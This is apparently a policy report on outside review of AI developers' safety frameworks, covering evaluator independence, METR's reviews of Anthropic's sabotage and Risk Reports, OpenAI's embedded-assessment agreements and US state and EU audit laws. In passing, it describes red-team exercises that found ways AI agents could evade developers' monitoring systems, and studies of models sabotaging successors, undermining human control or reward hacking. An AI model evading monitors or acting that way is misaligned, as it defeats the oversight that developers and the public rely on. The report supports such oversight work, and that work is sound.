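On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on its findings, and keep full editorial control. Accenture would not qualify unless the promotional work is insignificant.

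Evaluation organisations can have this problem too. Homewood and colleagues warn against reviewers that sell a developer other services, including model evaluations. That would rule out some of the evaluation organisations they recommend for joint teams, at least at developers that already pay those organisations for testing.

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would let Anthropic redact sensitive security, legal or commercial information from what they publish, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, but some redactions are needed to avoid helping attackers. Someone other than the developer should decide disputed ones.

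Embedded evaluators also face a social pressure that contracts can't remove. Chiodo says they get a desk and a badge, and go for Friday drinks with people they may have to criticise. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Pooled funding would weaken the link between a review's findings and the reviewer's income. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an industry or independent body would use it to pay for reviews. At the AAL-2 price of $1 million or more, one review a year for each of the twelve developers with frameworks would cost at least $12 million, which the leading developers could easily afford. But pooling the money would achieve little if each developer still chose its own reviewer.

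Insurers could also pay for reviews. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reviews. Brundage and colleagues like this idea, but accept that insurance is better suited to everyday risks from using AI than to deeply uncertain ones from developing it. Safety frameworks mostly concern the risks from development. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives beyond rare cases such as an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat.

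Accreditation would help a board or a customer tell whether a reviewer is qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose basic credentials in AI systems, auditing and ethics, with extra ones for specialities such as biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect reviewers' work and withdraw their credentials. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board.

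It is hard to decide what accredited reviewers must know while experts still disagree about methods. Strict rules could force reviewers to use outdated tests, and loose ones would let weak reviewers advertise a credential. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For now, it would be safer to accredit reviewers on independence, security and record-keeping, which older professions know how to check, than to prescribe particular tests of AI models.

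Changing reviewers every few years would limit friendships between reviewers and a developer's staff, and would stop the developer from keeping a lenient reviewer indefinitely. But it would also discard knowledge that takes months to build, and there are few replacements. Rotation also conflicts with AAL-3, which relies on a lead auditor staying for years. Developers could reduce these problems by keeping the same review organisation but rotating the individual reviewers who work inside the company.

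Waiting periods between jobs at a developer and at a reviewer are hard to require because few experts have no ties to AI companies. Many have worked at one and own shares they cannot quickly sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work while someone with no stake in the company leads the audit.

Having a separate body appoint the reviewer is the most promising of these ideas, especially if that body also controls the reviewer's pay. A developer could no longer shop for a lenient reviewer or punish a strict one by hiring someone else. The appointing body would need protection from industry influence, and it could not force a developer to open its records unless a law or contract required the developer to do so. Auditors in other fields can qualify their conclusion or decline to give one if a company withholds evidence without good reason. An appointed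 reviewer could do the same in public, which would partly address obstruction.

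## What have outside reviewers examined at AI developers so far?

Outside reviewers have tested many AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks from its models, and tried to evade the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents. METR did most of the published work. There is very little public evidence that anyone has checked a developer's conduct against its whole safety framework.

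### The promised compliance reviews

Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of its procedural compliance since at least May 2025, when version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained this promise in July 2026. At least one review was therefore due by November 2026. The policy requires Anthropic to commission the review, but not to publish the findings or announce that a review took place.

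Anthropic may have had a review with METR. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) mentions in passing that Anthropic had informally shared information about the use of its whistleblowing system in an "RSP review with METR". The article, by AIWI, an organisation that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, gives no date, scope or result for the review.

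METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work up to 5 November 2026, contains no compliance review of Anthropic. The only review of Anthropic on the list that predates AIWI's article is from October 2025 and covers the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, so AIWI may have meant that one. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR could also have done a compliance review privately, but no report on Anthropic's compliance appears to be public.

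Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its safety policy, and the company updates its board on these reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

Anthropic did publish a review of its own compliance in October 2024. Besides the late round of tests and the unmeasured safety buffer, it found two lapses. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required.

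Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It changed the policy in response to three of them and began tracking the missing techniques systematically. These judgements may have been right, but an outside opinion on the missing techniques would have been especially useful, because leaving them out can make a model look less capable than it is.

G42's promise of annual external audits goes further than Anthropic's, but isn't evidence that any have taken place.

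### METR's reviews of the sabotage risk reports

In a sabotage risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe through their own actions, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. The pilot report, from summer 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible and argued that this would also hold for some future models.

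Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. With both drafts, METR could also see what Anthropic was withholding from the public, which a reviewer needs to know to judge whether the redactions are reasonable.

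The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two reviews of it on 12 March, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revised version Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted copy. In its review of the revised version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the evidence was generally presented clearly but thought more analysis would help in some places. It expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version, and said it would publish another review if further changes materially affected its opinions.

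Publishing both reviews was a good decision. If a developer fixes a problem before the review comes out and the reviewer publishes only the final verdict, readers may conclude that the reviewer found no problems.

In both cases, METR assessed an argument about risk. It could have found that argument convincing even if Anthropic had broken other commitments in its policy, such as a deadline for tests.

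### When Anthropic must have its Risk Reports reviewed

In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic extended this kind of review to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The company says it will work towards comprehensive public reviews of these reports, but calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

External review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the missing information would prevent readers from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy), the board or the Long-Term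 Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

The second condition makes some sense, because if Anthropic publishes nearly all of the report, any expert can criticise it without special access. But experts may not have time to do so unpaid, and Anthropic can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything.

Williams and Freund criticise these conditions as narrow. They add that if Anthropic thinks too few organisations are suitable, it could help create more by committing to work with them, which would be a credible sign of demand.

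Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if the two conditions don't apply. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, and the Trust receives regular briefings. This is an improvement because company executives can no longer choose a reviewer alone or prevent a review that the Trust wants. However, the review can be private, so outsiders may never learn that the Trust requested it.

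The policy also sets rules for each review:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including the ways they can mislead |
| Independence | Incentives to be candid; no financial interest in Anthropic; no close personal relationships with its staff |
| Access | The Risk Report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights |
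| Timing | Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment |
| Questions | Whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, how to reduce the risks and whether the redactions are reasonable |
| Publication | Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review |

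The publication rules are strong and prevent Anthropic from suppressing a review because it dislikes the conclusion. Its example for independence is weaker, because it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. METR would have little trouble meeting this rule, since it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

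The timing limits what a review can achieve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Trust. If the reviewers receive it a week later and take the full 30 days, their comments arrive 37 days after the board got the report. The rules don't require Anthropic to hold back a model until the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

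It is also unclear whether external reviews are now compulsory. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, but it did not base this on any one released model. The rule on external review applies to a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that no such model exists yet. The question will soon matter, because Anthropic's last Risk Report came out in August and the next is due by February 2027.

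In the policy's table of plans for the threshold, Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports subject to external review, and doesn't mention redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

### The first reviews of Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 Risk Reports, although the company had not yet declared any model highly capable.

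In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report using non-public materials from Anthropic and confidential information from an earlier review. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the criticism concerned an internal Anthropic survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and their framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed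 up AI research before fully automating it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, but it agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since found further evidence that the model could not do this research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic had not justified it when it published the report. This finding is more useful than a simple pass or fail. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after people had used the model for months, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

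METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The review appears to have led Anthropic to make corrections, but not enough to satisfy METR.

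METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report. The first, released on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that models with access to important systems act against their developers' intentions. In the second, released on 5 November, METR covered automated research again and disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold.

These reviews covered only some sections of each report. Version 3.4 lets different reviewers take different sections, but in a compulsory review at least one reviewer must see each section. METR's work on misalignment and automated research would not meet that requirement by itself, because a Risk Report must also cover chemical and biological weapons.

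The reviews were also slow. METR published its review of the February report more than nine weeks after the end of that month. If Anthropic issues a report every three months, a new one will replace the reviewed report only a few weeks after a review that late. METR may have received the materials late, and the 30-day limit applies only to reviews under the formal procedure, but Anthropic and its reviewers will need to move faster if reviews are to influence decisions.

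A Risk Report could also provide some evidence of compliance. In it, Anthropic must describe any missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap and noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report. A reviewer with access to the company's records could check whether these lists are complete. However, the required questions don't include this check, and a reviewer who sees only the report couldn't make it.

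### Tests of models and monitoring systems

Outside reviewers have mostly tested AI developers' models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of advanced models that confirm or add to the evidence about their dangerous capabilities and safeguards. That definition doesn't include checking whether the company followed its own rules when it acted on the results.

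Governments have also taken part in outside review. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes its voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. This work concerned the security of OpenAI's systems, not the company's compliance with its Preparedness Framework.

In October 2025, METR published a summary of its advice on gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. This review dealt more directly with the safety framework, because METR examined the methods for experiments that OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework. The summary also included how OpenAI followed up on METR's recommendations. A review of this kind can show whether a developer's tests are good enough to support the decisions based on them.

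METR has also tested the systems that developers use to catch AI agents misbehaving inside their companies. In March 2026, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found a number of new vulnerabilities.

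Both exercises produced information that reading a framework could not. A developer may keep its promise to monitor its agents, but the promise is worth much less if an agent can evade the monitor. But attacking a monitor doesn't establish whether the company uses it everywhere it should, as Apollo Research also points out. To check that, an outsider would have to compare the company's list of running agents with the monitoring system's records.

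### The pledges of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture within days, while OpenAI took two months to sign its first agreements.

In an October proposal for investigating how AI agents could go wrong, METR said that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This would include the code used in training and the company's simulation tools.

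That standard is sensible because employees don't have access to everything either. A company could restrict an embedded evaluator's access to information about its chip purchases, for example, without breaking the pledge. But an employee can normally ask a colleague a question without getting the colleague approved first.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Goodfire studies the computations inside AI models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, which differ considerably:

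| Assessor | Question | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors can speak to |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error? | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Only one training run |
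| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment after training? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | No publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What can the inside of a model reveal about problems in training? | Internal models and systems | Mainly intended for OpenAI's own researchers |

Within these limits, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower. The two have preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

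Among outside reviewers, Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms for its work. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

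Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it regards as essential.

The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the relevant log, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but a true account of a problem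 might never become public if the company has no record of it or doesn't share the record.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a breach would probably not approach an assessor on those terms.

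Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside review. Its staff will use its software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

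### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

The agreements do not give assessors the same access as employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The lack of access to internal messages would matter most in a compliance review.

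Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine is not a neutral source, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but most of the restrictions it describes appear in the assessors' own announcements.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and wrote that "nobody had a good answer".

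OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements may well satisfy that accord, but Altman's pledge was more demanding.

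The agreements are still worth taking seriously. OpenAI is giving outsiders access to unreleased models and the records of its largest training run, and Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. A narrow investigation with good data can find more than a broad one limited to reading policies. The assessors have only just begun, so it's too early to tell from their findings whether the access is enough.

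Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That appears to be correct for this first phase. The closest thing to such a check might be a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, when Transluce would receive information on how test results affect model release decisions. If Transluce could compare individual decisions with the Preparedness Framework, the follow-up would be a partial compliance review.

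### What kind of review each one was

The table below sorts the known engagements by the question the outsiders asked. None of the adequacy reviews covered a whole framework, and most covered a single argument, test method or safeguard.

| Engagement | Date | What the outsiders examined | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes at OpenAI | 2025 | Security of OpenAI's systems | Model evaluation, including safeguards |
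| METR on gpt-oss | October 2025 | OpenAI's methods for tests under its framework | Adequacy review |
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Adequacy review |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Adequacy review |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring | March 2026 | Whether an attacker could evade some of its systems | Adequacy review |
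| METR on the February Risk Report | May 2026 | Anthropic's argument about automated research | Adequacy review |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 2026 | Internal models at four developers | Mainly model evaluation |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | The model before its release | Model evaluation |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | August 2026 | The behaviour of OpenAI's agents | Model evaluation |
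| SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | The model's abilities in biology | Model evaluation |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | The model before its release | Model evaluation |
| METR on the August Risk Report | October and November 2026 | Anthropic's arguments about misalignment and automated research | Adequacy review |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | October 2026 | Whether an attacker could evade it | Adequacy review |
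| Outside review at Google DeepMind | 2026 | The company's argument that a model could not secretly pursue its own aims | Adequacy review |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Whether models undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice | Model evaluation and adequacy review |
| METR at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Misbehaviour in one training run | Model evaluation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | From November 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Adequacy review |
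| Goodfire at OpenAI | From November 2026 | The inside of models during training | Model evaluation |

None of these engagements tested compliance with a whole framework. The table omits Accenture's partnership with Anthropic because it is unclear which of the three kinds it belongs to. Anthropic's annual review, if it has taken place, would be a compliance review, but it is meant to cover only the policy's main procedural commitments. If G42 has carried out its audits as promised, they would be the first to test compliance with a whole framework.

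## What do laws and government agreements require, and from when?

In the United States, a safety framework becomes enforceable when a state law requires the developer to follow it. California was the first state to pass such a law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes its own duties, which a developer can meet by following a code that calls for a framework. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force.

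The three state laws cover almost the same companies. A "large" developer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous year.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Framework | Outside review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers | Must publish and follow one | Not required | $1 million per violation |
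| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers | Must publish and follow one | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large developers | Must publish and follow one | Annual compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Firms that audit AI | None | Developers may choose to have one | Removal from the state registry and referral for enforcement |
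| AI Act, EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Required of those that sign the Code of Practice | Evaluation of models, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies | No legal duty | An external auditor, promised voluntarily | None |

### SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, as quoted from the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a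 model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, internal use of models and outside assessment. The law lets the developer decide what each approach is. For example, a framework stating that the developer rarely uses outside assessors might still satisfy the requirement on outside assessment.

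Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. For example, the developer with the biology filter could drop its monthly test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March. Until 30 March, the published framework would still include the commitment to monthly testing. A reviewer would need the internal date of the change to determine which version applied to the release.

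When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request.

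Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework. The law provides for no routine audits or inspections, so the attorney general will depend heavily on published documents, incident reports and employees. Each source has gaps. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A company whose model was stolen but not yet misused might therefore have nothing to report.

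The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a breach or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside reviewers among those who can receive such reports, so a safety researcher who told METR about a missed test would need another source of protection. This omission matters after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

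Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. This could be one of the law's more useful provisions because it also covers claims a company makes outside its framework. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53, and California has sued OpenAI, but courts will have to establish how closely a company must follow its written framework.

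### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators dropped both provisions and lowered the fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

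To develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs of oversight. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published on Public.Law, requires it to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The filing gives the state a contact for the company, but it isn't evidence that the company follows its framework.

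### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between the three state laws. The framework must cover the same ten subjects as in California.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. The legislative text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out what the auditor must report:

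- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, which include following its own
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework
- the audit's methods, the information examined, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

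The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is a fairly demanding compliance audit. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes. These rules may prevent leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare thousands of records.

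The word "substantially" leaves much to the auditor's judgement. If a developer followed its sign-off rule for 59 launches but broke it for its most capable model, one auditor might report substantial compliance, with one deviation, while another might conclude that the developer had failed the only case that mattered. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but the profession has not yet agreed on any for AI safety frameworks.

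The rules on independence are also incomplete. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. A firm that owned shares in the developer would clearly break the second rule. It is less clear whether a consultancy that sells the developer's products or a nonprofit that gets free use of its models would break it.

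The law is more flexible on expertise. An auditor can qualify by having experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of advanced models, so an accounting firm could lead an audit and bring in an evaluation organisation.

The state may see less than the auditor. Developers must send a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can also redact the copy that officials request. Another provision keeps secret any unredacted report the state holds, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. It would be better to give regulators an explicit right to the full report, since they can't judge whether a redaction hides a serious breach without reading the redacted text.

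Illinois's framework and audit requirements start on the same day, so the first auditors may have little conduct under Illinois law to examine, although California's SB 53 will have applied for two years by then. The Illinois text also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hired its auditor late in 2028 could publish its first report in 2029.

Even so, the Illinois audit could help the other two states enforce their laws. Most large developers will probably use the same framework in all three states, so a deviation from it published in Illinois would give the other attorneys general a reason to investigate. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that private citizens can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws, which makes the attorneys general especially important to enforcement.

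### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring developers to use them. The governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable methods for doing so. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it would assess. It must also set procedures for suspending designated auditors, for instance over poor cybersecurity or false statements in their reports. Developers do not have to hire a designated auditor, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislation tracker page.

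A developer might still want an audit under the state's criteria, because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues the developer over harm from a model. This is a sensible compromise, since the developer gets some credit for opening itself to scrutiny but can't gain immunity by hiring a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, it will be illegal to sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. People can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can investigate and remove them from the registry.

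Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one of its safeguards. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor can finish a favourable report and start negotiating for a job days later. The law also excludes anyone with an interest or relationship likely to impair their objectivity, which could cover a recent employee, but someone will have to judge each case. The looser rule may be a concession to the shortage of experts without ties to AI companies.

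Illinois will require audits from the day California's criteria for good auditors are due, a year before California's registry has to open. The first developers audited under the Illinois law will therefore have little official guidance on who is qualified when they choose an auditor.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for developers. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

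Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with these duties. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, are still bound by the Act and must show compliance in another adequate way.

Signatories must write a safety framework and give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories must therefore tell the regulator more than California requires, but can tell the public less.

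At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. American law does not combine adequacy and compliance reviews in this way, but here each company reviews itself.

The Code's independent evaluators assess only a model's risks, not the company's compliance with its framework. The Code makes an exception for signatories that can't find qualified evaluators, which could matter because reviewers are scarce. A fair test for applying it would be whether the developer started looking months before the launch or only a few days before.

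The Commission has stronger powers than an American attorney general has under the state AI laws. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. These powers, and the power to impose fines, took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did.

### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

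The accord names useful institutions, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The most visible action by a signatory since the accord is OpenAI's signing of four agreements with outside assessors. These agreements don't cover whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, so they are a poor substitute for an external auditor who would check that.

Congress could replace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license verification organisations and large developers would hire them for audits. That month, the firm also noted that a new Virginia law had ordered a study of a similar system. The Transparency Coalition, an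 advocacy group, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers will be able to comply with the state's law by meeting federal requirements that Illinois has designated as equivalent or stricter. To qualify, those requirements must include independent audits. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

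### When each duty begins

The laws themselves use phased adoption, mostly by calendar date:

| Date | Instrument | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|---|
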